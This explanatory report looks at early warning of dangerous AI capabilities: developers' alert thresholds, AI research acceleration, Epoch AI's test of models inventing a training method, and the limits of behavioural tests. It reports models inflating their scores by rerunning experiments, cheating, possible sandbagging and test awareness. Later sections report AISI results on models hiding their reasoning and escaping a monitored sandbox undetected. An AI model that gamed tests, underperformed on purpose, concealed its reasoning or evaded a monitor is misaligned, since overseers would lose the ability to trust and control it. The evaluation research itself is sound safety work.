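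Developers change the training data, learning rate and batch size from one model to the next. Howe's fixed range failed when either the learning rate or the batch size changed, and the proportional rule that replaced it has passed one blind test. The rule also gives little warning. If a capability appeared 60 days into a training run and the same proportion held, the warning would come about nine days earlier.

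## Early warning for dangerous capabilities in practice

Developers of leading models already try to get early warning of dangerous capabilities, mainly by testing how models behave. They decide in advance what level of ability would be dangerous, test how close a model comes to it, and try to leave a safety margin.

### Alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, defines critical capability levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. One such level is the ability to give people with modest resources enough help with a biological or chemical weapon to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google runs early warning evaluations before it first releases a new leading model outside the company, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers.

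An alert threshold lies below the critical level. Google designs it to show when a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. A simple formula (an illustration, not Google's own) is

$$\text{alert} = \text{critical} - rt - e$$

where $r$ is the rate of progress, $t$ is the time until the next assessment and $e$ is an allowance for measurement error. Suppose a score of 60% on some test marks the critical level, scores have been rising by 3 points a month, the next assessment is four months away, and the test may underestimate the model by 5 points. The alert threshold is then 60 − 12 − 5 = 43%. If progress doubles to 6 points a month, it has to fall to 31%.

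Google may test more often or change the threshold if progress is too fast for the margin. It may also change the threshold after an alert if it decides the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. An alert first leads to a closer investigation, so Google can tolerate more false alarms than it could if every alert cancelled a release.

The method depends on scores rising before the capability becomes dangerous. If every model so far has scored at the floor, the measured rate of progress is zero and the formula gives a threshold of 55%. A model could go from the floor to well past 60% between two assessments. Google's evaluators try to give models suitable tools and extra computing power during tests, which may raise a weak ability's score above the floor.

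In April 2026, Google added tracked capability levels, which are lower than its critical ones. An update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that these should help Google spot less extreme risks sooner. One level covers help with weapons that could cause significant but not severe harm. Another covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level if it can find and use details of its own situation, and get around basic oversight, well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control without further precautions. Google then reassesses the risk periodically, including the risk from using the model inside the company.

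Tracked levels give earlier warning if models acquire the milder form of a capability first. But a model reaches a tracked level only when it shows the milder form in its behaviour, so reaching that level is different from having a precursor.

### Thresholds on the pace of AI research

Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are among the most closely watched, because faster research leaves less time to prepare for other dangers. Google defines two critical levels for this kind of AI. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

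Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the pace it had before AI began to speed it up. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company concluded in August that it had not reached this threshold, but was less confident than before.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was even less sure after studying Anthropic's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed their early warning threshold. In an earlier review (2026), METR had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low.

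Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed its threshold. The range is too wide to establish whether the pace has doubled. It also makes safety margins hard to set, because a margin that lasted six months at the old pace would last between two and nearly five months at the new one.

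A threshold based on the pace of progress also gives no lead time by itself, because it describes an effect that has already occurred. Developers need a lower alert threshold or an earlier signal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks several possible signals, including how much staff use AI agents, how researchers spend their time, and how many experiments they run. Use of agents could rise before research speeds up, but it could also rise without speeding up research much. All these measures describe how people work with models and what they produce, not the computation inside the models.

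Critics also doubt that developers will act on a warning. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts an exchange about the third version of Anthropic's safety policy. Nathan Calvin objected that the policy abandons the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The extra lead time from detecting a precursor would help little if the developer ignored the warning.

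### Whether any decision has rested on a precursor

No developer is known to have released, delayed or restricted a model because of a precursor found inside it. Google's rules for alert thresholds mention test results, expert assessments and "other sources of information", which would allow evidence from probes or circuits but does not require it. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon lists both AI research levels as not reached. That verdict alone does not show whether anyone looked for unfinished mechanisms.

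Developers may use such evidence without publishing it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative about the risk. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that internal evidence has influenced a decision, but they have no good reason to assume it has.

### A low score at inventing a training method

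In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI, a research institute, tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one in a paper they had never seen. The human method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on, 3,000 hours of GPU time each, and no internet access. It then measured each model's improvement as a share of SDPO's.

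Sol achieved 15%, while Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Under more generous scoring, Sol achieved 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower. The 15% figure compares methods after similar amounts of time and excludes gains that Sol could not legitimately claim. Even the remaining improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

Both models had repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better result. If a useless method's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true mean. In the transcripts, both models recognised that this would inflate their scores.

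Any of the five explanations for a near-chance score could apply here. Each predicts a different result if the evaluators change the test.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The ability to invent methods is absent | Experts find nothing promising among thousands of sampled proposals, even after brief fine-tuning on other inventions |
| Some components are missing | The score rises sharply when evaluators supply one part, such as the idea or working code |
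| The model finds a good method but does not submit it | Transcripts contain good ideas that the model dropped, or probes rank its ideas better than its own choices do |
| Success is rare | A few of many repeated projects succeed, and the gains remain in fresh training runs |
| Another behaviour gets in the way | The score rises when rerunning experiments no longer helps the model |

Epoch AI's further tests provide some evidence about missing components. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they did not need to invent the method. They still fell short of it, and so did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. The models therefore had trouble carrying out the right idea as well as finding it. Engineers could test the models' ideas separately by implementing the best proposals that the models had abandoned.

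Fable 5.1 also shows that a model can have a good method and fail to submit it. It began to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. An evaluator would have missed this from the final result alone but could find it by reading the transcript, without using probes.

Rare success is the explanation that takes the most compute to check. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds in fewer than 5% of projects, an evaluator would need 59 projects without a success, or 177,000 GPU-hours at 3,000 per project. Sampling many short proposals would take much less compute, but somebody would have to recognise the good ones.

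To test whether the reruns kept the models from pursuing better ideas, evaluators could retrain each submitted method with new random seeds and tell the models in advance that only those runs would count. The models might then spend their computing time on better ideas, although they might not have any.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. Tracking progress on simpler engineering tasks could help evaluators predict when the score will rise if the main problem is carrying out experiments, but it would help little if models lack good ideas. Comparing model generations on the original task could also mislead evaluators. Astra achieved the highest score, but Owen and Bye attribute most of it to memorisation of the paper.

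The low scores are also consistent with METR's finding that research at Anthropic had sped up. Epoch AI tested whether a model could complete a project alone, whereas METR studied a company in which people can supply whatever the models lack. A model can therefore make research much faster while scoring very low on a test of full automation. Evaluators who relied on this test for early warning of acceleration would detect it far too late.

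### When the safety case depends on weakness

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but made no redactions.

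Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also begins its argument with capability, claiming that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include three that would each make a low score less reassuring: these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes, relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and models might recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

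How much reassurance a low score gives depends on how often the test would miss a real capability. Suppose evaluators initially see a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. If their test would miss it 30% of the time, and a model without the capability always fails, then after a failed test the chance is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9} \approx 3.2\%$$

If the test would miss it 80% of the time, the chance falls only to 8.2%, so the same result barely supports a claim of low risk.

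The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability stops applying when the developer trains a stronger model. Effective safeguards may still work on the next model, though the developer would have to test them again. Finding a precursor of the capability would be most valuable here, because it could show that a limitation the developer still relies on is about to disappear.

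### Why a capable model might score low

Poor elicitation is the simplest reason an evaluation can miss a dangerous capability. Google acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's dangerous abilities than its own evaluators do, so it tries to make its tests conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect others to try much harder than it does, so it may use its own research progress as evidence of what a model can do. Fine-tuning can reveal some abilities that prompting misses, but it may teach the model an ability rather than reveal one it already had.

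A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a check for sandbagging in OpenAI's GPT-5. An AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that sandbagging was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating. In Epoch AI's experiment, the models tried to make their results look better, so sandbagging is not an obvious explanation for their low scores.

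Sandbagging is a greater concern if models can tell when someone is testing them. In one test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs. A model may consider this and still do its best. To check, evaluators could compare its scores on similar tasks with and without signs of a test. Comparing runs in which it did and did not raise the question would be harder, because only about 20 of 500 runs would fall into the second group, and those runs might differ in other ways.

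Checks like METR's also depend on models writing down the reasoning that matters. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make this kind of oversight possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

One of their tests used mathematics problems that models had to solve without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take the student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of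 thousands of words. A model that can work out more without writing could also underperform deliberately without leaving a trace in its text, though the mathematics test does not show that any model has done so.

Another of AISI's results shows how a refusal can look like inability. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in only about 16% of them. An evaluator who counted refusals as failures would have seen almost no improvement over earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions,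 and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where a task requires long reasoning.

### Internal warnings or wider margins

The case for internal warnings rests largely on these problems with behavioural tests. A model that recognises a test might change its answers while its activations still contain the relevant information. Internal evidence could also make a low score more informative. In the example where a test misses a capability 80% of the time, suppose a separate internal check would catch half of the missed cases. If that check also found nothing, the chance of a hidden capability would fall from 8.2% to 4.3%. This assumes the two methods miss different cases, but a probe trained on the same unrepresentative questions as the test could miss the same ones.

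Behavioural testing is also getting harder in areas where warnings matter most. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. If developers study alternatives only after their tests fail, they will have no alternative that anyone has tested on large models.

One argument for putting behavioural tests and safety margins first is that nobody knows the precursor of any major dangerous capability. A developer can lower an alert threshold today without knowing how the capability works. It can also run more attempts, use stronger elicitation and test separate milestones, and these methods all measure something close to the harm. An internal warning system would first need training runs in which the suspected precursor is blocked, and a known false-alarm rate.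 The best example so far concerns induction in small models.

Wider margins also have drawbacks. A lower threshold triggers more investigations of harmless models, and commercial pressure may lead a developer to raise it again. A margin also doesn't help if the score stays at its minimum until the capability appears. Still, for decisions developers must make now, tests and margins are much better supported than precursors. Internal methods currently look more useful for investigating a suspicious low score, because the evaluator then has a specific explanation to test.

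Research on precursors might also help developers build dangerous capabilities sooner, because a developer who knows which component a model lacks can try to train that component. Experiments with small models support this concern. Zucchet and colleagues removed a long plateau in learning facts by supplying attention patterns from a model that had already learned the task. A similar method would not directly produce a new capability, because it requires a model that already has the capability. Aoyama and colleagues showed which properties of the training text make induction heads form, and this kind of knowledge would be easier to exploit.

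Anthropic gave a related reason for its redactions, that the information could accelerate other AI developers. The redacted information was about its research process, not precursors, and Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping such information from rivals. But the same objection would apply to publishing a precursor that predicted a valuable capability well.

Developers could publish the false-alarm rate and lead time of a warning method and show the mechanism only to outside reviewers. METR's access to Anthropic's data suggests that this is feasible. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about the risk, but readers could not check most of the evidence that had persuaded it.
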